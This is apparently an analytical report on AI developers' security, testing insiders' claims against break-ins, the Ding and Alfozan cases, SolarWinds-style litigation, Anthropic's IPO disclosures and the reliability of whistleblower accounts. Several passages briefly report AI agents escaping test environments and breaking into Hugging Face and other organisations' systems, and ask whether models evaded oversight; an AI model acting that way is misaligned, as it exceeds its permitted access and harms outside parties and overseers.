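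Anthropic's staff had made few specific security complaints that Cathedral could confirm. When Jacob Coxon resigned, he wrote that such a project should not be launched from a private company's Slack. Infobae's writer thinks the break-in proved him right, but Coxon seems to have been objecting to a private company taking the gamble, not to the security of its chat software. The break-in better supports Daniel Kokotajlo's remark that other AI companies are not much better than OpenAI. Pedhapati had asked the Times why OpenAI was using Slack to build its "nuclear Manhattan projects", a question that also applies to Anthropic.

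### The conviction in the Google case

Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is the only person in these cases whom a jury has convicted. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco found him guilty of stealing confidential information about the company's AI technology. The details below come from the indictment and press reports of March 2024, so they are prosecutors' allegations, and the jury didn't necessarily have to accept every one to convict him.

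Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. Over about a year he uploaded more than 500 confidential files, including what prosecutors called the building blocks of the data centres that trained Google's AI models, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Meanwhile he was secretly working for two Chinese start-ups. He had founded one, and the other paid him $14,800 a month, according to SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024), citing The New York Times. In a document advertising his own company, he wrote that it only needed to replicate and upgrade Google's platform and then adapt it to China.

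Google learned of some of the uploads in December 2023 and sent an investigator to question him. He said he had only wanted a record of his work. He then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google later found out that he had been pitching his company to investors in China, and reported him to the FBI. A company spokesman said Google had "strict safeguards" against such theft, but they had missed most of a year's copying.

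The case confirms that a trusted employee could steal valuable technical secrets from a frontier developer for months in 2022 and 2023. Unlike Hacktron's break-in, it is direct evidence from the period many insiders complained about, though at a different company. Leopold Aschenbrenner used the case to argue that a start-up's defences must be worse than Google's. The verdict supports his example but isn't evidence for that comparison.

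The Ding case also contradicts the reasoning of the security official in Edouard Harris's story, who wasn't worried about theft because no Chinese model resembled his laboratory's work. Google caught Ding because of his uploads, not because a Chinese model resembled Google's.

NDTV describes the charges as theft "on behalf of China". The 2024 reports describe start-ups and don't mention an intelligence service directing the Google employee. Coxon would probably count him as the kind of person he had in mind, but a recruit at Google doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic has one.

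### The charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. A judge set his trial for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*), but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

Prosecutors say that OpenAI hired Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi, in July 2025. On 30 September 2026 the company found a recorder behind a television in a San Francisco executive conference room where staff discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to enter it for meetings.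 In their complaint, prosecutors allege that he went in and looked behind the television on 5 October, and that security staff found a similar recorder in his bag that day, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*.

OpenAI dated the installation of the device to about 28 September, two days before its staff found it, but prosecutors' November filings suggest that somebody had been recording there for weeks before anyone noticed. Prosecutors wrote that Alfozan's computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). The files total more than 160 hours and include at least one meeting with representatives of a foreign government,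 according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times.

None of the insiders had warned of hidden microphones. The case offers some support for the complaint by Reuters' five sources that too much information was open to all staff. Prosecutors say Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. He also asked about meeting rooms, calendars and the places where executives met. The press accounts are less clear about what he learned. The recorder might count slightly in OpenAI's favour, since a person who could read everything he wanted on his own computer would have less need to bug a room.

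#### Spying and the charge

Officials' statements about the arrest went beyond the charge. US attorney Craig Missakian said it showed his office pursuing "those who seek to steal our technology", and FBI director Kash Patel called protecting American superintelligence research a counterintelligence priority. But prosecutors told the court in mid-November that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*.

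They then partly changed their position, writing in the filing of 23 November that many of the recorded conversations might involve trade secrets and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while recording. The next day a prosecutor said in court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse nevertheless granted bail of $1 million and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

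Alfozan's Saudi contacts have a plausible innocent explanation. NDTV reports that a member of the royal family had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, and he had said he hoped to work in the Saudi technology industry one day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). His lawyers say that he has no covert ties to the government and portray him as an over-curious tinkerer. That portrayal is harder to reconcile with the dozens of recordings that prosecutors say he sorted by date and renamed by subject. Someone hoping for a good job in Riyadh could have wanted inside information without any government asking for it, though prosecutors may yet find that a government did ask.

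### What the events leave unproven

None of these events shows a state stealing model weights. Hacktron stopped at a store of code that probably doesn't contain them, Cathedral reached office systems, Ding took data-centre secrets, and prosecutors accuse Alfozan of recording conversations. As far as anyone has reported, nobody involved in the three incidents of 2026 tried to take the weights, so the incidents didn't test the defences around the models, although an Infobae article concludes that they were stopped by those strong defences. The closest thing to a test was Cathedral's attempt to break into Anthropic's own software, which reportedly failed after a few days and is mildly encouraging for Anthropic.

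A successful intrusion by researchers in 2026 doesn't prove what security was like in 2023 either, because by then attackers' tools had improved enormously and companies had changed their systems, in some ways for the better. The evidence from 2023 is the theft from OpenAI's staff forum and Ding's copying at Google, both of which involved technical secrets.

Two other insider claims gained support from OpenAI. The two employees who complained about the monitoring of models under test look largely right. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring alert in June didn't lead staff to stop the tests, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face until a week after it happened. The other claim, that OpenAI had moved a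 quarter of its production engineers to security work, rested on one of Reuters' sources. The Tribune's account of OpenAI's partnership announcement gives the same share, though it calls them product engineers.

In the table, "untested" means that none of the events provides real evidence for or against the claim.

| Insider claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects (five people, to Reuters) | Hacktron reached the monorepo through staff accounts in 2026 | Supported for 2026, and probably true earlier |
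| Outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information from OpenAI with relative ease (the same five) | Outsiders got in during 2023 and 2026; no known case involves a foreign government | Partly supported |
| OpenAI's security could not stop foreign actors from stealing weights or important algorithmic secrets (Aschenbrenner) | The 2023 intruder took details of GPT-4's design; nobody is known to have reached the weights | Partly supported for secrets, untested for weights |
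| Hundreds of engineers could have bypassed controls and stolen GPT-4 (Saunders) | None | Untested |
| OpenAI did not monitor its newest models properly during tests (two employees, to The New York Times) | Staff let the tests continue after an alert, and OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week late | Supported |
| OpenAI did not regularly review internal tools such as sandboxes (three people, to Reuters) | Its agents escaped from a test environment, but partly through flaws that nobody had known about | Partly supported |
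| OpenAI brushed aside warnings or acted on them too slowly (two employees, to The New York Times) | Objective-See's report stalled; Hacktron's led to a fix in about 14 hours | Partly supported |
| OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work (one person, to Reuters) | The account of OpenAI's November announcement gives the same share | Supported |
| Other AI companies are not much better than OpenAI (Kokotajlo) | Ding's thefts from Google and Cathedral's access to Anthropic | Partly supported |
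| China has spies at OpenAI and Anthropic (Coxon) | Ding worked at Google; Alfozan is Saudi, and his charge is not espionage | Untested |
| State attackers regularly stole leading models' weights (insiders, to Gladstone) | No public case | Untested |
| Nothing can have been stolen if no equal Chinese model has appeared (a security official, as Edouard Harris retold it) | Google discovered Ding's thefts from his uploads, without any such model | Contradicted |

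## Internal warnings as evidence in court: SolarWinds and other companies

Several of the insiders' claims remain untested because the companies hold the records that could test them. Investigators and courts can make a company hand over its e-mails, slides and chat messages. In 2023 the SEC based a fraud case on such records against SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network management software. Nobody seems to have brought a similar case over how a frontier developer guards its models, so SolarWinds is the best guide to how much weight a court would give an engineer's warning.

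### The attack and the SEC's complaint

Hackers got into SolarWinds' network and hid malicious code in an update to Orion, its main product. Customers installed the update in 2020 because it came from SolarWinds with a genuine digital signature, and the code then gave the hackers a way into the customers' networks. According to *SolarWinds Dismissed*, an analysis by Tannenbaum, Rudawski and other lawyers at A&O Shearman, the update potentially exposed thousands of customers, and experts widely attribute the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the victims. SolarWinds discovered the code in December 2020 and told investors two days later.

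The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, on 30 October 2023. It had never before brought a cybersecurity case against an individual security chief. It accused them of overstating the company's security and hiding its risks from October 2018, when SolarWinds returned to the stock market after a period in private ownership, until January 2021. In its complaint the SEC quoted or described many internal documents and messages:

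- In 2018 an engineer warned in a presentation that the company's remote access was "not very secure". An intruder, he wrote, "can basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late".
- Brown wrote in a 2018 presentation that the state of security "leaves us in a very vulnerable state for our critical assets".
- In 2019 he wrote that access to critical systems and data was "inappropriate".
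- In June 2020, while looking into an attack on a customer, he wrote that SolarWinds' "backends are not that resilient".
- In September 2020 staff sent Brown a document warning that engineers couldn't keep up with the number of security problems coming in.
- In October 2020 an employee told a customer that SolarWinds had seen no similar attacks, then admitted to a colleague in a message that this was a lie.

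Several of these resemble what OpenAI's employees told reporters in 2026. But having poor security isn't securities fraud, even if the company knows about it. The SEC had to show that SolarWinds had told the public something different, and it relied mainly on the "Security Statement", a page on the company's website. The page described SolarWinds' access controls, password rules, network monitoring, secure software development methods, and use of the NIST framework, a well-known set of federal security guidelines.

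### Which claims survived

Judge Paul Engelmayer, in New York, dismissed most of the SEC's case on 18 July 2024. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts alleged are true and decides only whether they would break the law, so he did not find that anyone at SolarWinds had lied. *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds* (Pillay, Riely and von Moltke, 2024) summarizes his 107-page opinion claim by claim.

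| What the SEC objected to | Internal facts it relied on | Result | The judge's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls in the Security Statement | Staff had administrator rights well beyond what their jobs required | Survived | The facts blatantly contradicted the statement |
| Passwords in the Security Statement | One product's default password was "password"; a server's was "solarwinds123" | Survived | SolarWinds had said it enforced complex passwords |
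| Brown's blog posts, podcasts and press releases | The same weaknesses | Dismissed | Too vague for an investor to rely on |
| Risk warnings to investors before the attack came to light | Known weaknesses, and customers' reports of odd activity | Dismissed | The warnings were detailed enough, and SolarWinds did not yet know of a serious attack |
| The announcement of December 2020 | The earlier customer reports | Dismissed | SolarWinds gave the big picture two days into its investigation |
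| Internal accounting controls | Weak protection of software and code | Dismissed | That law concerns accurate financial records |
| Procedures for passing information up to executives | Two misclassified customer reports and one warning that Brown didn't pass on | Dismissed | A few mistakes don't show a faulty system |

The surviving claims depended on clear differences between what SolarWinds said publicly about its security and what it did. Its statement that it enforced complex passwords, for example, would have been false if a server's password was "solarwinds123". SolarWinds argued that it had written the statement for customers, but Engelmayer answered that anyone could read it, including investors. He did not rule specifically on the other three practices the statement described.

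By contrast, Brown's phrase "very vulnerable" does not contradict any specific public statement. He had written in a blog post that SolarWinds "places a premium on the security of its products", and a company can do that while its critical assets are in danger. The judge called remarks of this kind "corporate puffery".

Brown's presentations mattered more as evidence of what he knew. To prove this kind of fraud, the SEC must show that someone knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. According to Pillay and colleagues, Engelmayer found that Brown's presentations showed he had information contradicting the company's statements on access and passwords. Engelmayer attributed Brown's knowledge to SolarWinds.

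The failed accounting claim would have had the widest effect. The SEC argued that software and code are company assets, so a listed company must keep adequate controls over who can reach them. If it had won, an insider's evidence of weak security could have been enough for a case even without a false public statement. Engelmayer thought this would have "sweeping ramifications" that Congress had not written into the law.

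The claim about passing information upwards failed, even though Brown had not passed the 2018 warning about remote access up the chain and staff had misclassified customers' reports of suspicious activity in May and October 2020. The SEC conceded that SolarWinds had a proper system for reporting incidents, so these mistakes didn't show that the system was bad. The same reasoning bears on many insider complaints, because an employee who says her warning led to no action has probably described one lapse and would need several more to show a pattern.

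### How the case ended

The quotations in the SEC's 2023 complaint gave a worse impression of SolarWinds than the full record supported. After both sides had examined the rest of the company's records, the SEC agreed in a 2025 joint statement of facts that during the relevant period SolarWinds had assigned access by role, enforced password complexity, used the NIST framework and tested its software for weaknesses. This doesn't prove that everyone always followed the rules, and one server could still have had a very weak password. But it weakened the contrast that the case depended on.

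The parties announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it. On 20 November the SEC dropped the remaining claims "with prejudice", so it can't bring them again. SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing and accepted no conditions except a promise not to pursue the government over the lawsuit.

No judge or jury decided whether the Security Statement was false. The SEC wrote in its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), that it was dismissing the case "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. It didn't give a reason. Tannenbaum and colleagues link the dismissal to the new administration's preference for cases about clear fraud. The 2025 concessions probably mattered too, because they would have made the case hard to win.

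The dismissal also left Engelmayer's ruling in place. Other judges don't have to follow it, because it is a trial judge's opinion, but it remains the most detailed guide to when a statement about cybersecurity can support a fraud claim. Shareholders can also still sue over such statements. In 2022, SolarWinds agreed to pay $26 million to settle a suit by its investors, who had relied partly on accounts from former employees.

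### Whether lawsuits silence the people who write warnings

Many security professionals disliked the SEC's case because of how it might affect their work. Industry groups filed briefs against it, and Tannenbaum and colleagues mention a fear that it would discourage security teams from looking for weaknesses. A security team has to describe problems bluntly to get them fixed, and its chief may have to make them sound urgent to get a budget. If a regulator can later present these warnings as an admission of wrongdoing, the chief has reason to phone his boss instead, or to send the report through a lawyer to keep it confidential. The next chief then finds no record of the problem. A chief who never looked for weaknesses would also leave less evidence against himself than a diligent one.

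The obvious reply is that SolarWinds got into trouble over what it told the public, and could have avoided it by correcting its website. The SEC sued none of the engineers whose warnings it used, but it did sue Brown, who it alleged had also approved and promoted the Security Statement. Keeping quiet inside the company might not have saved him either, because Engelmayer inferred from Brown's job that he must have known about actual security incidents. A written warning can also protect its author. Brown would have had a much better defence if he had asked in writing for the page to be corrected and his superiors had refused.

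The reply works well for engineers but less well for security chiefs. A chief who finds that the company's website overstates its security can usually tone down his own slides more easily than he can persuade the sales department to admit a weakness to customers. The SEC could reduce the temptation to tone down warnings by suing only the company, unless the person who wrote the warning personally misled someone. Nobody seems to have measured whether security chiefs have written less since 2023, so the size of the effect is unknown.

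### Twitter and Georgia Tech

Twitter fired its head of security, the well-known hacker Peiter Zatko, in January 2022. That July he complained to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. He alleged that about half of Twitter's staff had access to live systems and user data. He later told the Senate that he had learned, shortly before he was fired, that the company had been warned that at least one Chinese intelligence agent was on its payroll. Twitter said that it had fired him for poor performance and that his account was full of inaccuracies.

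Zatko could point to Twitter's legal duty, under a 2011 settlement with the FTC, not to mislead users about its security and to run a proper security programme. No court ruled on whether his allegations were right. Elon Musk added them to his case for escaping his agreement to buy Twitter, but he completed the purchase in October 2022, before the trial. None of the agencies appears to have announced a finding on Zatko's main claims. In August 2022, a jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent, but he had left the company years before Zatko arrived.

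Two members of the cybersecurity team at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, got further. In 2022 they sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the money recovered. The Justice Department joined the suit in 2024. It alleged that a laboratory doing research for the Pentagon had no antivirus software until December 2021 because the professor in charge didn't want it. It also alleged that the university gave the Pentagon a security score of 98 out of 110 for an environment that didn't exist.

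Georgia Tech denied wrongdoing and said the research wasn't confidential. Its research corporation settled in September 2025 for $875,000, of which the two men received about $201,000, without any finding of liability. The government did not need to show that anyone had stolen anything, because it was a customer alleging that the university had billed it for protection it wasn't getting.

Craig and Koza had an advantage over Zatko because their claim concerned a score submitted to a customer on a known date, which anyone with the records could compare with the laboratory's computers. Zatko's complaint covered a whole company over several years, and the agencies that received it were not required to act on it.

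### What a case against an AI developer would need

These cases suggest that an internal warning at an AI developer is useful in court only if the company made a specific claim, a document from the same period contradicts that claim, and the company owed its audience a duty not to mislead. Such duties include those owed to investors under securities law, to the government under the False Claims Act, and to users under consumer protection law.

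Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" is a general judgment, like Brown's slide. It would help show what the board members who received it knew, but only if the rest of the evidence contradicted a claim OpenAI had made about its defences. Similarly, the e-mails from two OpenAI employees about monitoring could support a case only if the company had made a promise about how it monitored its tests at that time.

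William Saunders's testimony that hundreds of engineers could have stolen OpenAI's most advanced systems comes closer to the SolarWinds case. In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that included "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". The testimony and the commitment both concern model weights, and perhaps the same months.

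OpenAI would have a decent defense. It had made a promise about the future, which is fraudulent only if the company didn't intend to keep it. Being able to exploit a flaw also isn't quite the same as having permission. The problem at SolarWinds was excessive permissions, which would be easier to prove. The commitments were voluntary and made to the government, so it isn't clear who could sue over them. An investor would have to show that she relied on them when she bought shares, or that they affected the price.

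The law against securities fraud applies to any sale of shares, including sales by a private company like OpenAI. But private investors can get answers from a company that the public never sees, so an outsider may not know which claim to compare with an insider's account. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later signalled that it would not go ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anything OpenAI wrote about security in the draft filing will stay out of public view unless it revives the plan.

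Government contracts may offer a more practical route. If a developer certifies to the Pentagon that it meets security requirements, an engineer who knows otherwise can sue under the False Claims Act. The court keeps the complaint sealed at first while the Justice Department investigates. That suits a warning about an unfixed flaw, since press coverage might help an attacker. But the requirements would probably cover the systems that handle the government's data, and might not extend to the servers that hold the model weights or the channels where staff discuss training methods.

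### Anthropic's stock-offering documents

Anthropic now has shareholders to whom it owes a clear duty. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. It published the full version in late October, a few weeks before its shares began trading.

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic published 93 pages of risk factors, more than twice the 38 published by the rocket and AI company SpaceX. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned that states or its own insiders might gain access to its models and other intellectual property, that spies might apply for jobs under false identities, and that outsiders might pressure employees to share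 secrets.

These passages mostly protect Anthropic. An engineer who wrote in an internal message that a foreign service could probably get in would agree with the prospectus. Engelmayer also rejected the SEC's argument that SolarWinds should have described its risks in greater detail, writing that "[s]pelling out a risk with maximal specificity may backfire".

But warning investors that something could happen may mislead them if it has already happened. In 2018 Google's lawyers and policy staff wrote a memo about a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. They warned that disclosing the flaw would bring scrutiny from regulators. Soon afterwards, Google's parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue over this, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.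 That court's decisions bind the federal trial courts in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters.

Cathedral Systems told Anthropic in early October, before the public filing, that it had broken into the company's systems. If Anthropic described unauthorised access only as something that might occur, a shareholder could try the argument that worked against Alphabet. The shareholder would have to show that the break-in was important enough to affect an investor's decision. Anthropic would answer that Cathedral reached a limited set of business systems. Slack messages that staff sent after the break-in was discovered would be valuable evidence of how serious they thought it was.

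Anthropic made at least one specific claim about security that an internal document could contradict. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, which relays Reuters, reports that Anthropic delayed the pre-training of a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protections against theft of its weights and intellectual property. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* reports that the claim is on page 52 of the filing, where Anthropic added that it might pause development again if it judged its safeguards inadequate for a model's new abilities.

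The claim specifies an event, its length and the reason for it, so e-mails could contradict it. They could show that Anthropic was really waiting for chips, or that training began before engineers had finished the new protections. Nobody has reported any such e-mails, and Anthropic would have been reckless to invent the episode in a document that so many lawyers had checked. If the claim is true, it is a substantial concession that the existing protections weren't good enough for the new model. It would also be a counterexample to Will DePue's view that AI leaders can't give up speed for security, since Anthropic told investors that such pauses could reduce its revenue and help its competitors.

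Anthropic also told investors about four models that got into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic blamed a testing partner for mistakenly leaving the internet connection on. It said it had found no evidence that the models coordinated or tried to evade oversight. An internal analysis from before the filing that concluded they did either would directly contradict this account. A message showing that Anthropic's staff had known about the open connection would also contradict it, although that would concern the safety of its tests more than the protection of its secrets.

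The law is stricter on companies over registration statements than it was on SolarWinds in the SEC's main fraud claims. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue Anthropic over an important false statement without proving that anyone knew it was false. In the SolarWinds case, Brown's presentations helped to show what he knew. An investor suing over the offering would instead need to show that an insider's warning was correct, and an alarmed e-mail from one engineer wouldn't establish that without logs or a colleague's confirmation.

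Hindustan Times reports that the public version contained more risk disclosures than the confidential one Reuters had seen. Companies that go ahead with an offering have to publish their earlier drafts, so readers can see whether Anthropic mentioned the delay from the start or added it later. If Anthropic added it later, the delay may have happened over the summer, or the SEC's reviewers or Anthropic's lawyers may have asked for more detail.

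Anthropic has probably made its most precise claims about security outside the prospectus. In May 2025 it announced stricter protections for its models, including requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and limiting how much data could leave the systems that held them. These claims are closer to SolarWinds' statement about passwords than anything in a list of risks is. A record showing that one engineer could routinely get the weights without a second person's approval would contradict the first claim. Anthropic wrote the announcement before it had public shareholders, but Engelmayer's reasoning about the Security Statement suggests that a page still on the company's website could count as information for investors, whoever the company wrote it for.

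Anthropic will soon have to make more such claims. Since December 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks and who oversees the work. If Anthropic's financial year matches the calendar year, its first annual report should appear by about the end of March 2027.

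## How much weight the claims deserve

The break-ins and arrests tested only some of the insiders' claims. Readers have to judge the rest by the accounts themselves, and seven features of an account should affect how much it changes their minds.

- What the person could see. An engineer who opened a folder may not know why it was open, but she is unlikely to be mistaken that it was.
- How specific and checkable the claim is. Someone who names a system and a month gives the company and her colleagues a chance to contradict her, which people who are guessing tend to avoid. Hardly any evidence could refute the bare statement that security was bad.
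- Whether documents exist. Nobody writes an e-mail to win a dispute that hasn't started, so a message from the time is better evidence than a memory of it.
- What speaking cost. People seldom give up money or a career for a story they know to be false. The cost is evidence that they believe the story, which they may do and still be wrong.
- What the speaker gains. A gain counts mainly against the claims that serve it, so Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund casts more doubt on his story of the dismissal than on his warnings about security.
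- How old the knowledge is. A perfectly accurate account of 2023 may be a poor guide to a company that has since moved its code and hired a new security chief.
- Whether the sources are independent. Five people who each saw the open folder are worth much more than five who heard about it from the same colleague.

Adding these factors into a score would be a mistake, because a person's access limits how much weight the others can add. A named, sincere witness who gave up a fortune to speak still provides almost no evidence about something she had no way of seeing.

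### What five sources are worth

The value of independence is easiest to see with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the starting odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the updated odds. Odds of *n* to 1 correspond to a probability of *n*/(*n* + 1).

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts at even odds on the claim that an AI company left its research code open to every engineer. An engineer then says that it did, and the reader thinks she is twice as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false.

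| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Five independent sources | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1 | 97% |
| Five sources repeating one conversation | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Three sources repeating one conversation, and two independent ones | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Five sources repeating one conversation, and the company's permission list for that month (ratio of 20) | 2 × 20 = 40 to 1 | 98% |
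| Five sources repeating one conversation, and a demonstrated break-in through an ordinary engineer's account (ratio of 50) | 2 × 50 = 100 to 1 | 99% |

One good document therefore shifts the odds more than four extra witnesses, even independent ones. But its likelihood ratio applies only to what it records. A permission list that gives every engineer access to the code is about equally probable whether or not a foreign service has copied that code, so for the claim that one has, its ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. The break-in raises those odds only a little more.

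Newspaper readers usually can't tell whether a report's sources are independent, and even a small chance that they share an origin greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose each of five sources would make a claim with probability 1/2 if it were true and 1/4 if it were false, and the reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that all five are repeating one conversation. The probability of hearing the claim from all five is then 0.9 × (1/2)^5 + 0.1 × 1/2, or about 0.078, if it is true, and 0.9 × (1/4)^5 + 0.1 × 1/4, or about 0.026, if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 3, compared with 32 if the sources were certainly independent. For a reader who started at even odds, the probability that the claim is true falls from 97 per cent to 75.

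Five people agree far more often because they are repeating a story than because each noticed the same thing separately, so their agreement is a reason to suspect a common origin. That suspicion is much weaker when each witness describes something different, such as a folder that only their own team used. Reuters merged what its five sources said about OpenAI into single statements, so readers can't look for such differences.

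The result also depends on the starting odds. If the reader had begun at 1 to 10 because the claim seemed unlikely, five independent sources would raise the odds only to 3.2 to 1, or a probability of 76 per cent.

### How often internal reports turn out to be right

Data from other industries offer some guidance on how much weight to give a claim initially. NAVEX sells reporting hotlines and case-management software. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. Of the allegations on which investigators reached a decision, the median organisation found 44 per cent at least partly correct, and the middle half of organisations ranged from 28 to 62 per cent.

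The rate varied a lot with the subject and the reporter:

| Type of report | Share found at least partly correct |
|---|---|
| Data privacy and protection | 74% |
| Confidential and proprietary information | 73% |
| Retaliation | 16% |
| Reporter gave a name (median organisation) | 50% |
| Reporter stayed anonymous (median organisation) | 34% |

The 73 per cent figure shouldn't be applied directly to complaints that AI companies leak information, though it looks encouraging for the people who make them. The category covers any report about confidential information, so many of these reports may concern one employee and one file. A complaint that the whole company shares too much is harder to prove and more awkward for the managers who judge it. The figure has also varied, from 57 per cent in 2022 to 78 per cent in 2024, which suggests that it depends partly on how companies sort their cases.

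Employers may uphold few retaliation claims because employees often misread why a manager punished them, or because employers are reluctant to find against themselves. NAVEX's data can't distinguish between these explanations, because its customers investigate their own cases. The 16 per cent rate is therefore weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal.

The gap between named and anonymous reports is relevant to the press accounts, but less than it seems. Investigators often can't question an anonymous reporter, and at the median organisation only 31 per cent of anonymous reporters ever returned to the reporting system. A journalist can call an unnamed source again, so such a source is closer to NAVEX's named reporters.

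Any such rate also depends on which cases it leaves out. NAVEX excludes cases that investigators closed for lack of information, which probably raises all its figures. The Office of Special Counsel, which takes disclosures from US federal employees, received 1,757 of them in fiscal 2024, according to Federal News Network's *Office of Special Counsel has 'growing staffing concerns' amid record caseload*. The office sends only some of them on for investigation. If, hypothetically, investigators looked into 100 and confirmed 70, the office could truthfully report a rate of 70 per cent of the disclosures investigated or about 4 per cent of those received.

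Accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than two million internal reports made to over 1,000 listed American companies between 2004 and 2017. Managers were 47.7 per cent more likely to substantiate a secondhand report than a firsthand one, they wrote in *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). They attribute this to people often filing petty complaints about their own treatment but seldom about somebody else's. Firsthand witnesses of serious wrongdoing may also keep quiet because they took part in it.

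A later summary in Harvard Business Review, *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025), describes secondhand reports as nearly twice as likely to be substantiated. This could be the same result expressed as odds instead of a rate. For example, if managers substantiated 35 per cent of firsthand reports, a rate 47.7 per cent higher would be about 52 per cent, which roughly doubles the odds.

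The finding doesn't prove that the secondhand reports were more accurate. *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) followed it up with experiments, which suggested that managers suspect firsthand reporters of self-interest and trust people who pass on a colleague's concern. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how managers see the reporters. The finding is still a reason not to dismiss William Saunders's testimony merely because he may have learned of OpenAI's vulnerabilities from a colleague, but it doesn't support claims about something no one witnessed.

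*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) compares companies that employees had reported to the US government with a control group, rather than relying on managers' verdicts. Misreporting fell at the accused companies relative to the control group, and the effect lasted at least two years. This suggests that many of the allegations had substance, since a company with honest accounts has little misreporting to reduce. But the attention alone could have made accountants more careful, and the method can't show what share of the allegations were true.

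None of this research covers people who took security complaints to the press. The hotline studies also have the weakness described in the worked example, because Stubben and Welch got their reports from NAVEX, so their results and the 2026 benchmark come from the same supplier's customers. At most, these studies support starting at even odds for an ordinary internal complaint, and probably at better odds for a specific complaint about information.

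### Who speaks and who stays quiet

Public accounts are not a fair sample of what employees know. People who lost an argument or a job have more reason to talk and often less to lose. Their grievance doesn't make them wrong, and sometimes they have it because they were right. But an employee who thinks the security is fine has little reason to contact a reporter, and the reporter would have little to publish. The published accounts will therefore make staff seem unhappier than they are.

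Insider accounts are also skewed by who stays silent. Confidentiality terms, unvested shares and work visas all discourage people from speaking, and the security staff who know the most are probably the most careful. If a company discovered that a foreign service had copied its models, lawyers, and perhaps federal investigators, would order the few people who knew to say nothing. Insider accounts may therefore overstate everyday discontent and miss the worst facts entirely.

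Journalists watch OpenAI more closely than its rivals, which adds another selection bias to the public accounts. The New York Times attributes the extra scrutiny to the dozen or so worrying incidents involving OpenAI's models, but those incidents have little to do with whether a spy could copy research. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models escaped from tests and attacked other systems.

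Two companies with identical flaws could produce very different numbers of critics, which would distort a comparison between them. Suppose one has 5,000 employees, of whom one in 1,000 would talk to a reporter, and the other has 2,500, of whom one in 5,000 would. The first would produce about five critics, while the second would have about a 61 per cent chance of producing none.

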